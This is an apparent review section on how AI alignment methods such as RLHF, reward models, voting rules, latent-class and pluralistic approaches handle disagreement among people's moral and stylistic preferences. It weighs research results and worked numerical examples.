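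Comparisons may not show which kind of loss people have. If raters always choose the position closer to their own, each pair of the positions −1, 0 and +1 splits them 50/50 under both kinds of loss. A reward model then receives the same data in both cases, even though the best position differs. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are.

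Noisy choices can be more informative than noiseless ones, because people choose less consistently when they care less. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the middle beats an end in 61 percent of comparisons when loss is the square of distance, and an end beats the middle in 56 percent when loss is the square root of distance. The reward model would then rank the middle and the ends correctly in both cases.

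*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* measures how much better or worse off each person is with a given model than with a random choice between two options. By this measure, when two people's preferences are exactly opposed, whatever one gains from a model the other loses, so no single model can serve both.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the outcome can be. They define the *distortion* of a training method as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 1 would mean that no average utility is lost. They assume that each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula with her own utilities, and they write *β* for the largest utility difference a user can have between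 two answers, in the formula's units.

Their first result is that some loss is unavoidable. If each user provides one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*<sup>−*β*</sup>) / (1 − *e*<sup>−*β*</sup>)

which is about 2.5 when *β* is 5. In the kind of population that produces this loss, about 20 percent of users value one special answer at 1 and all other answers at 0. The remaining 80 percent value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With *β* at 5, the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one almost cancel out, so every pair of answers splits users about 50/50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others 0.08, but nothing in the comparisons shows which answer is special.

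RLHF can do much worse than this minimum. If training doesn't limit how far the model can move from the original, RLHF's distortion is at least about *β* for large *β*, and it grows no faster than *β*². If the trained model has to stay close to the original, as it usually does, distortion can grow exponentially with *β*. This can happen when raters mostly compare answers with a popular one that the original model almost never gives. The fitted scores are then accurate for those comparisons but may misrank the answers the model does give. Direct preference optimization, a common alternative that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion in this analysis. A method that looks for a mix of answers no other mix can beat achieves the minimum.

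The researchers constructed these worst cases, which do not show how much utility existing chatbots lose. But good results on average would not guarantee good results for everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that even the best guarantee for a whole population does not carry over to groups within it.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) examines populations with several types of user. It finds that if everyone has to share one model, the best target is the average reward across types, but developers need additional information about the raters to learn it. Even a little of this information can help substantially.

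Without information about individuals, developers can make progress only by assuming something about how preferences are distributed. Aouad and colleagues' *sign estimator* is an example. Standard training fits scores to the percentage of raters who choose each answer. The sign estimator instead chooses scores that put the preferred answer ahead, by any margin, in as many comparisons as possible. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the ranking by average utility if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average.

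The symmetry condition rules out lopsided distributions, however many peaks they have. A bell curve satisfies it, and so do two equally large camps at equal distances from the average. A single peak with a long tail on one side violates it, as does the earlier population of 60 and 40 percent, where the sign estimator would choose A just as the standard method does.

The researchers tested the sign estimator on 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers with 200 simulated raters, each a language model imitating a real American based on that person's survey answers. The standard method disagreed with the population's average preference on 12 percent of pairs, and the sign estimator disagreed on 8 percent. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences (0 degrees for a perfect match, 90 for no relation) was 63 degrees with the standard method and 41 with the sign estimator. The simulated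 preferences were not symmetric, so the sign estimator can help even when its assumption of symmetry fails. Simulated raters may differ from each other less than real people do, and the sign estimator's advantage grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences.

### Does low agreement show several peaks?

Some researchers infer from raters' disagreements that human preferences have several peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) calls human preference inherently multimodal, citing agreement rates between raters of only 63 to 73 percent in three well-known datasets used for RLHF.

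At least three explanations fit those rates. If each rater independently chooses A with probability *p*, two raters agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The table shows what each explanation would require if every pair of answers were equally divisive.

| Explanation | 63% agreement | 73% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same preference but chooses noisily | Each rater picks the better answer 75% of the time | 84% of the time |
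| Two fixed camps | 75% of raters against 25% | 84% against 16% |
| One broad peak, and raters choose consistently | The average rater is 0.7 standard deviations from indifference | 1.0 standard deviation |

Only the second explanation involves separate peaks. As with the Moral Machine, repeated answers from the same people would help rule out pure noise, but we would need graded answers or many answers from each person to distinguish two camps from one broad peak.

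*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence against treating all disagreement as noise. It examined two datasets in which several people had rated the same answers. Raters' preferences diverged on 39 percent of answer pairs in the first and 24 percent in the second. The researchers read samples of these cases and traced most disagreements to identifiable features of the answers or the prompt. Answer length played a part in 38 percent of the sampled disagreements in the first dataset and 44 percent in the second, unclear prompts in 20 and 22 percent, and errors that some raters may have missed in 14 and 24 percent.

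The researchers inferred these causes from the text without asking the raters. Noise could also produce this much disagreement. Four raters with the same preference, each picking the better answer 88 percent of the time, would disagree on 40 percent of pairs. Even if all the disagreements are genuine, most are about style, and people who prefer short answers may have the same moral views as people who prefer long ones.

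Wang and colleagues offer more direct evidence from repeated ratings in the same two datasets. In one of them, people rated how helpful an answer was on a five-point scale. The ratings were at least 2 points apart for 43 percent of answers and formed what they call separated clusters for 28 percent. But each answer had only three to five ratings, and samples that small often have gaps even when opinion has a single peak. Suppose 5, 15, 50, 25 and 5 percent of people would choose the five points in order. If three of them were picked at random, their ratings would be at least 2 points apart 41 percent of the time and would skip a value in between 24 percent of the time. These figures are close to the real ones.

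Their own reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer. This distribution had several peaks for 63 percent of the answers with both low and high ratings, but also for 38 percent of those on which all ratings were within 1 point. The model seems to have learned something about disagreement, but it also seems to produce several peaks where the raters show little disagreement.

The harmlessness ratings may be the most relevant part of these data for moral judgment. Raters were fully consistent on harmlessness in 87 percent of cases, but many of those cases were probably easy, because both answers to an ordinary question are usually harmless.

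In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim and Weibel (2026) asked people to rate the same content as text and as audio. For text, they needed about nine raters per item for the average rating to reach near-good reliability (0.74, where 1 is perfect). This implies that the ratings of any two individuals correlate at only about 0.24. Text and audio ratings agreed hardly better than chance, so some of what raters report depends on whether they read or hear an answer. Noise and stable differences in taste would both lower the reliability of a single rater, and this measure does not separate them.

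Reward models tend to fail to reflect disagreement among raters, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues found that standard models favored one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. This was true even of models trained on every rater's choice instead of only the majority's.

### Language models on questions that divide people

If training favors one typical set of preferences, the finished models should match people best where people agree. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, using 1,618 personal dilemmas from the Reddit forum that also supplied the stories for *Scruples*. They compared the share of people who found the behavior acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that called it acceptable.

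When nearly everyone agreed, the models' verdicts split in close to the same proportions as people's. On the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models were off by 34 percentage points on average. With about 32 human verdicts and as many from the model for each dilemma, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 10 points. The models often defaulted to a single verdict, usually "acceptable". A model that always gave the same verdict would be off by 50 points on an even split.

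The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy, made up 82 percent of the values they mentioned, compared with 35 percent for people's ten most common. Part of the gap may arise because the models judged versions of the stories that another language model had rewritten to disguise their origin, while the commenters judged the originals. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) similarly found that the strongest models usually reached the same verdict as the human majority but gave systematically different reasons.

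In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied everyday advice, such as whether to confront someone or stay calm. They collected ten people's preferences on each of 2,262 scenarios and instructed 25 language models to recommend one of two actions. When people were evenly divided, a model's repeated answers still agreed with each other more than 91 percent of the time on average. Even when nearly everyone preferred the same action, some of the best models recommended the opposite in 15 to 20 percent of cases.

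A model's agreement with itself is not surprising, since a person asked the same question twenty times would also repeat herself. Agreement between models is more telling. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models from different families, and the answers agreed at least 83 percent of the time, even on scenarios that divided people evenly. Ten coin flips would agree about 62 percent of the time by the same measure. Someone who asks another chatbot for a second opinion will therefore probably get the same answer. They do not conclude that a chatbot should choose its advice at random in proportion to public opinion, and they leave open what it should do when people disagree.

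*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) likewise found that models can appear aligned with people on clear cases of organ allocation but diverge sharply from them on contested ones.

The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to be partly responsible. *SimBench* (2025) found that raw models predict the distribution of human answers better than instruction-trained models do on questions that divide people, but worse on questions where people agree. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that this training made models of nearly every family and size worse at predicting human behavior, and that their more predictable output does not fully explain the decline.

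But reward models cannot be the whole cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could produce answers in specified proportions. In three model families, the versions trained to follow instructions did worse than the raw versions. One of those families, according to its public description, was trained on example answers without RLHF. The raw models were also unreliable at the task, so the later training made an existing weakness worse.

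## Methods that do not assume one typical person

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, so when raters split over an answer, its score falls somewhere between their ratings. To avoid this, some researchers keep the whole spread of scores, while others sort raters into types, hold an explicit vote or train systems to give different people different answers. A few projects ask the public about general principles rather than particular answers. Most of these methods still have to combine people's views when a single decision is needed, and they often do so by averaging.

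### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model outputs a distribution of possible scores for each answer. One version outputs the center and spread of a bell curve. Another assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores, so its distribution can have more than one peak. When raters compare answers A and B, training adjusts the two distributions so that a score drawn at random from A's is higher than one drawn from B's as often as raters preferred A.

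A wide spread suggests that something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, affects the choice. When the researchers trained a model on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, the spread was widest where the two standards conflicted. They then ranked answers by the low end of each distribution instead of its average. This made the model much less likely to rank harmful answers to trick prompts above harmless ones, because those harmful answers score well on helpfulness but badly on harmlessness.

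Comparisons give only indirect evidence about the spread of scores. If scores follow bell curves, A beats B about 60 percent of the time when A's average score is 0.25 higher and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1. The percentage is the same when A's average is 1 higher and the standard deviation is 4. Distinguishing these cases requires comparisons with other answers.

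Wang and colleagues' diffusion reward model can produce a distribution of any shape. A language model first turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers. A small network then starts from random noise and uses those numbers to remove the noise in ten steps, leaving a set of scores for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. Each run starts from different noise, and 32 runs make up a distribution.

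On five benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the better answer, this model averaged 66.2. Two models trained on the same data averaged 62.3 with single scores and 64.1 with a fixed grid of quantiles. But another model that can output only bell curves reached 66.1, so the ability to output several peaks may not explain the gain. The model's distributions are somewhat realistic. Where several people had rated an answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, the model's distribution was about 0.80 points from theirs on average, compared with 1.03 for a method that predicted the same distribution for every answer.

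A spread of scores can also reflect the model's uncertainty about what raters would say, rather than disagreement among the raters. When Wang and colleagues dropped the 30 percent of decisions with the most uncertainty, their model's accuracy at picking correct solutions to mathematics problems rose from 51 to 57 percent. People don't divide into opposing groups over which solutions are correct, so the spread there reflected the model's errors. For ordinary use, Wang and colleagues average the 32 runs into one score.

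Both methods describe opinion about one answer at a time. If half the raters love answer A and hate B, and the other half feel the reverse, each answer gets a distribution with two peaks, but the distributions don't show that the people who love A are the ones who hate B. To represent groups of raters who share views, a model has to link each person's judgments of different answers.

### Sorting raters into types

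Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, make that connection with latent classes. An AI system that uses their classes scores an option *a* as

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*t*) × *V*<sub>*t*</sub>(*a*)

where *P*(*t*) is the share of people in class *t* and *V*<sub>*t*</sub>(*a*) is the option's value to that class. The formula comes from philosophical work on moral uncertainty, in which *P*(*t*) is how confident someone is that a moral theory is correct. Martinho and colleagues replace that confidence with the theory's popularity. They illustrate the method with two imaginary AI systems that choose public policies, one based on a single set of preferences and one on several classes, and find cases where the two choose differently.

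Separating the classes can correct the error in the earlier example of the friend's affair, where a single fitted score ranked the majority's answer first although the minority felt more strongly. If a latent class model recovers both groups, the formula ranks the minority's answer first, which is correct if the aim is to maximize average utility. This requires several choices from each person, because the model estimates how strongly a group feels from how consistently its members choose.

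The formula is still an average, though. If each class values an option by adding up weighted features, such as lives saved and money spent, the result equals the score that one imaginary person with the average weights would give. The classes help to estimate those weights correctly but have no further effect on the decision.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues keep the groups separate throughout. They assume that people largely agree on what each value means but differ in how much weight they give it. Each person reports which of two courses of action better serves each value and which they prefer overall. From these answers, the algorithm learns one shared measure of each value, along with a set of weights and a way of acting for each cluster of people.

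The algorithm suits a population like the one in the earlier stolen goat example, where two neighbors both praise loyalty to kin and respect for property but rank them differently. It is less suited to judgments about fairness, because people disagree about what fairness requires. So far the researchers have tested it only on simulated societies.

A set of clusters can be judged by two measures. *Representativeness* is how often a cluster's ranking of two actions matches its members' own rankings, averaged over people. *Conciseness* is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree. More clusters usually improve the first and worsen the second, so the measures help to choose a useful number of clusters, but they do not show that the clusters are real. Cutting a single-peaked population in half can produce clusters that score well on both, since people on opposite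 sides of the cut will often disagree.

### A test with planted types

Researchers cannot check whether a method has found the right number of moral types among real people, because nobody knows the true number. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, avoided this problem by inventing a population. AllotNet is a small model of how people decide who should get scarce humanitarian aid. Before training it, Nowak defined eight moral types, each with its own weights on seven criteria, and simulated about 98 million choices by people of these types in five regional groups.

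The model has eight "experts", each a list of weights, and a "gate" that decides how much each expert counts for a given participant. Its training data didn't include anyone's type, yet it ranked the seven criteria in the correct overall order. When Nowak compared the model's grouping of participants with their true types, the adjusted Rand index was 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. Labeling each group with its most common true type gives 83.5 percent of participants the right label. Most of the confusion was between two pairs of types. One expert accounted for most of a planted bias toward one's own group, so the bias can be switched off.

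This is the best result here for recovering types, but the test favored the model in three ways. Nowak simulated eight types of people and gave the model eight experts, so it did not have to infer the number of types. The simulated people weighed the criteria by the same kind of formula that the model uses. The differences between the simulated types were also strong enough to detect, which may not be true of differences between real people.

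The gate assigns people to types using their circumstances and behavior, such as country, answers to introductory questions, response speed and how often they skip a dilemma, but not which options they choose. In the simulation, many of these clues depended on a person's type, which also made the types unusually easy to separate. Real people with opposed moral views may live in the same town and answer at the same speed, and this gate would separate them poorly.

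AllotNet also averages the experts' scores before it predicts a choice, whereas a latent class model averages the predicted choices. The difference matters when the gate splits its weight between experts. Suppose a participant is equally likely to be one of two types. One type gives options A, B and C scores of 4, 1 and −4, and the other gives them −4, 1 and 4. Each type would choose the compromise B about 5 percent of the time, so a latent class model predicts 5 percent. Averaging the scores first gives 0, 1 and 0, so AllotNet predicts B 58 percent of the time, which creates a peak at an option that few people of either type would choose.

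A harder test would simulate a continuum, or five types, and check whether the method still reported eight types. The method might not pass, since a mixture model split a single homogeneous population every time in simulations by Toffalini and colleagues. Nowak has not trained AllotNet on real choices. The planned study will be far smaller than the simulation and will compare AllotNet with a statistical model better suited to small samples.

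### Votes that turn out to be averages

Noothigattu and colleagues applied voting to Moral Machine data in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used comparisons from about 1.3 million people to estimate how much weight each person gave to every kind of character and circumstance. They then averaged these weights into one summary model. For each new dilemma, the system treats the summary as a description of the whole electorate and applies a voting rule.

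Their central theorem is that a wide range of voting rules all pick the option with the highest score under the average weights. This makes the system fast, and its designers don't have to argue about which of those rules to use. But it also means that holding a vote gives the same result as using the average weights directly. The method suits a population whose opinions have one symmetric peak. If opinion has two peaks, the average weights may describe nobody. Martinho and colleagues also object that averaging can fail to account for minority preferences.

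The alternative is to keep every person's weights and use them to predict and count everyone's vote on each dilemma. With about twenty weights per person, 1.3 million votes would take tens of millions of multiplications for each option, which a modern chip can do in a fraction of a second. Martinho and colleagues nevertheless consider this method too slow for a machine that has to decide in a split second. The lack of data is a bigger obstacle, because most visitors answered too few dilemmas to estimate that many weights reliably.

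In a smaller project, *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee and colleagues worked with a charity that delivers surplus food and modeled each voter separately. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff each helped build a model of their own views on who should get a donation. The models ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings by Borda count. This method requires no assumption about peaks, but it takes hours of each participant's time.

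### What a voting rule should guarantee

Social choice theorists compare voting rules by their *axioms*, properties that a fair rule should have. One axiom is unanimity, which says that if everyone prefers A to B, the rule should not rank B above A. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge and colleagues showed that standard reward learning can violate even this. Borda count always respects unanimity when it can give each answer any score. But a reward model scores answers by their features, so it cannot change one answer's score without changing the scores of similar answers. As a result, the scores that best fit all the comparisons may rank an answer above one that everyone prefers to it.

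Ge and colleagues designed a rule that respects unanimity and also follows the majority's ranking whenever some set of feature weights can reproduce it. But Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. In their review, An and Du treat conflicts between such conditions as unavoidable. They also warn that when a computer learns a voting rule from examples, a property that held in training may fail on new cases.

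Raters can also gain from lying under Borda count. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* analyzes *random dictatorship*, a rule that removes this incentive. For each question, the system picks a person at random and answers as that person would. Nobody can gain by exaggerating, because a person's report counts only when that person is picked. The rule gives every camp influence in proportion to its size, but doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If a few people have a lot to lose and everyone else is nearly indifferent, the rule can miss almost all of the possible benefit.

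### Putting the worst-off group first

To protect minorities, a developer can maximize the benefit to whichever group does worst. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues sorted raters into groups, trained a reward model for each, and trained the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' rewards. They reported that minority groups' win rates improved by more than 33 percent over standard training, without worse results for the majority. However, they had constructed the groups themselves, so the experiments do not show that the method can find groups among ordinary raters.

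Max-min suits a population with a few distinct groups whose interests partly overlap. Its weakness is that a group's size has no effect on the result, so one percent of the population can determine the outcome if nothing satisfies them. If an algorithm splits off a small cluster by mistake, that cluster gets the same power.

A *welfare floor* is a milder version, in which the system maximizes average benefit on the condition that nobody falls below a set level. *Algorithmic Impact* shows that this amounts to ordinary averaging with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. The paper tests floors on choices about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. Under each of standard training, random dictatorship and the highest possible average benefit, some of them were worse off than if the system had chosen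 between answers at random. Floors limited the harm but lowered the average, and most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people.

The floor can severely limit the system when two people have exactly opposed preferences. If it requires that neither do worse than under random choice, the system can't give either of them any net benefit, since one's gain is the other's loss. This holds even if everyone else sides with one of them.

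### More than one answer

All of these rules produce one policy for everyone. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways a language model can avoid that.

- An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the range of reasonable answers. (The Overton window is the range of views that a society considers acceptable.)
- A *steerably pluralistic* model can take on a particular perspective when someone asks for it.
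- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Presenting a range of views works for any distribution of opinion, including one with no center. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and a list of views is little help to a person who needs a recommendation. Matching the distribution is useful for predicting survey results, but it is an odd way to give advice, since two people with the same problem could get opposite answers by chance.

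Steering is the most practical of these methods when the decision mainly affects the user, and commercial chatbots already let people save instructions about how they want to be answered. Steering by values is harder. Ghate and colleagues built 288 user profiles, combining values from World Values Survey answers with style preferences, and tested whether six language models and reward models could pick the answer each user would prefer. The best models chose correctly less than 75 percent of the time when given a full profile with about 200 value statements. They exceeded 99 percent when given only the relevant parts of the profile, partly because the researchers had kept only test items that a strong model got right under those conditions.

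The main difficulty was finding what mattered in a long description of a person. When a user's values favored one answer and their preferred style favored the other, the models tended to choose the one that matched the style. Without a profile, the reward models leaned toward secular values and long, confident answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Personalization cannot settle decisions that affect several people, because it lets whoever is using the system decide for the others. A self-driving car can't follow its passenger's view of whose life matters more, because pedestrians' lives are also at risk. A hospital needs one rule for allocating kidneys. Even private advice can affect others, as when someone asks whether to report a colleague.

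### Asking the public for principles

Before combining people's views, developers can also ask about general principles instead of particular questions. People who would answer a particular question differently may accept the same general principle, especially if they can discuss it or vote on one another's proposals.

In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles for judging answers. About 1,000 Americans used an online platform called Polis to propose principles and vote on each other's, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. Anthropic reported two opinion groups, with high agreement between them on most statements.

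The two groups are weak evidence of two camps. Polis maps participants by their votes and uses k-means to divide them into two to five groups, so it always produces at least two. The average participant also voted on only about 3 percent of the statements.

Polis finds principles with broad support by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose 95 percent of a group of 900 people accept a statement, but only 30 percent of a group of 100 do. Overall support is 88.5 percent, but the product is 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29. A statement that 75 percent of each group accepts has less overall support, but its product is 0.56, so it ranks higher. The rule protects a minority that the algorithm has identified, but it also removes the most divisive statements, even though a chatbot will still get questions about those subjects.

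Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. Anthropic later added a principle from the project, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

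For its collective alignment project, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to rank possible chatbot replies and explain their choices. The company compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It found broad agreement and changed the document in some of the places where people disagreed with it. However, broad agreement with the document does not show how much participants agreed with one another. If 70 percent agree with the document on every question, the other 30 percent could be the same people each time or different ones.

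These two projects are the clearest cases of large developers using these methods. Their influence is indirect, because the company decides which suggestions to accept and how to use a sentence in training. Researchers have mostly tested the statistical methods on benchmarks, existing survey data and simulated people.

### Wishes that people do not have yet

The most ambitious proposal for changing the distribution, and one of the oldest, is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It suggests that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, instead of following their present wishes. The AI would then act on the results only "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere".

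Yudkowsky did not assume that people's extrapolated wishes would cohere. He distinguished *spread*, which is uncertainty about what a person would come to want, from *muddle*, which is conflict within the person's own wishes. An extrapolated wish would count toward a decision only if many people shared it, others did not strongly oppose it, and it was neither too uncertain nor too conflicted. He also wanted the AI to meet a higher standard for taking a positive step than for preventing something people would regret.

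The proposal therefore suits a population whose views would form one peak after reflection, even if they form several today. If several peaks remained after reflection, the AI would do nothing on the questions that divided them unless its designers added another rule. Nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation, and it may not have a single result. For example, a person's conclusions could depend on the order in which she hears the arguments.

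### Dividing one lottery prize

The methods are easiest to compare on a single question, such as how to divide the $6 that one of two workers won by lottery in the experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden. Among the American spectators, 54 percent divided the money equally, 29 percent left it all with the winner and 17 percent chose something in between.

| Method | Winner gets | Loser gets |
|---|---|---|
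| Mean of all choices | $4.08 | $1.92 |
| Mixture, if people mind each dollar of error equally | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Mixture, if they mind the square of the error | $4.08 | $1.92 |
| Mixture, worst-off type first | $4.50 | $1.50 |
| Majority vote | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Pluralistic answer | depends on who asks | depends on who asks |

The mean falls between the two main types, where there are few people. A mixture model would identify both types correctly, but the recommended division depends on how much people mind a division they consider unfair, and on whether the aim is to help people on average or to protect the type that does worst. Putting the worst-off type first leads to a division halfway between the two types, even if one type included 99 percent of the people.

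The vote gives a clear result among Americans because an outright majority favors the equal split. Norwegians would vote the same way, but most people in China and India opposed redistributing money won by chance, so anyone building a worldwide system would first have to decide who gets a vote.

A pluralistic chatbot could explain both positions to someone curious about fairness, or help a user apply the one she holds. But if the two workers ask it to divide the money, the winner can steer it toward $6 and the loser toward $3, and it still has to make one payment.
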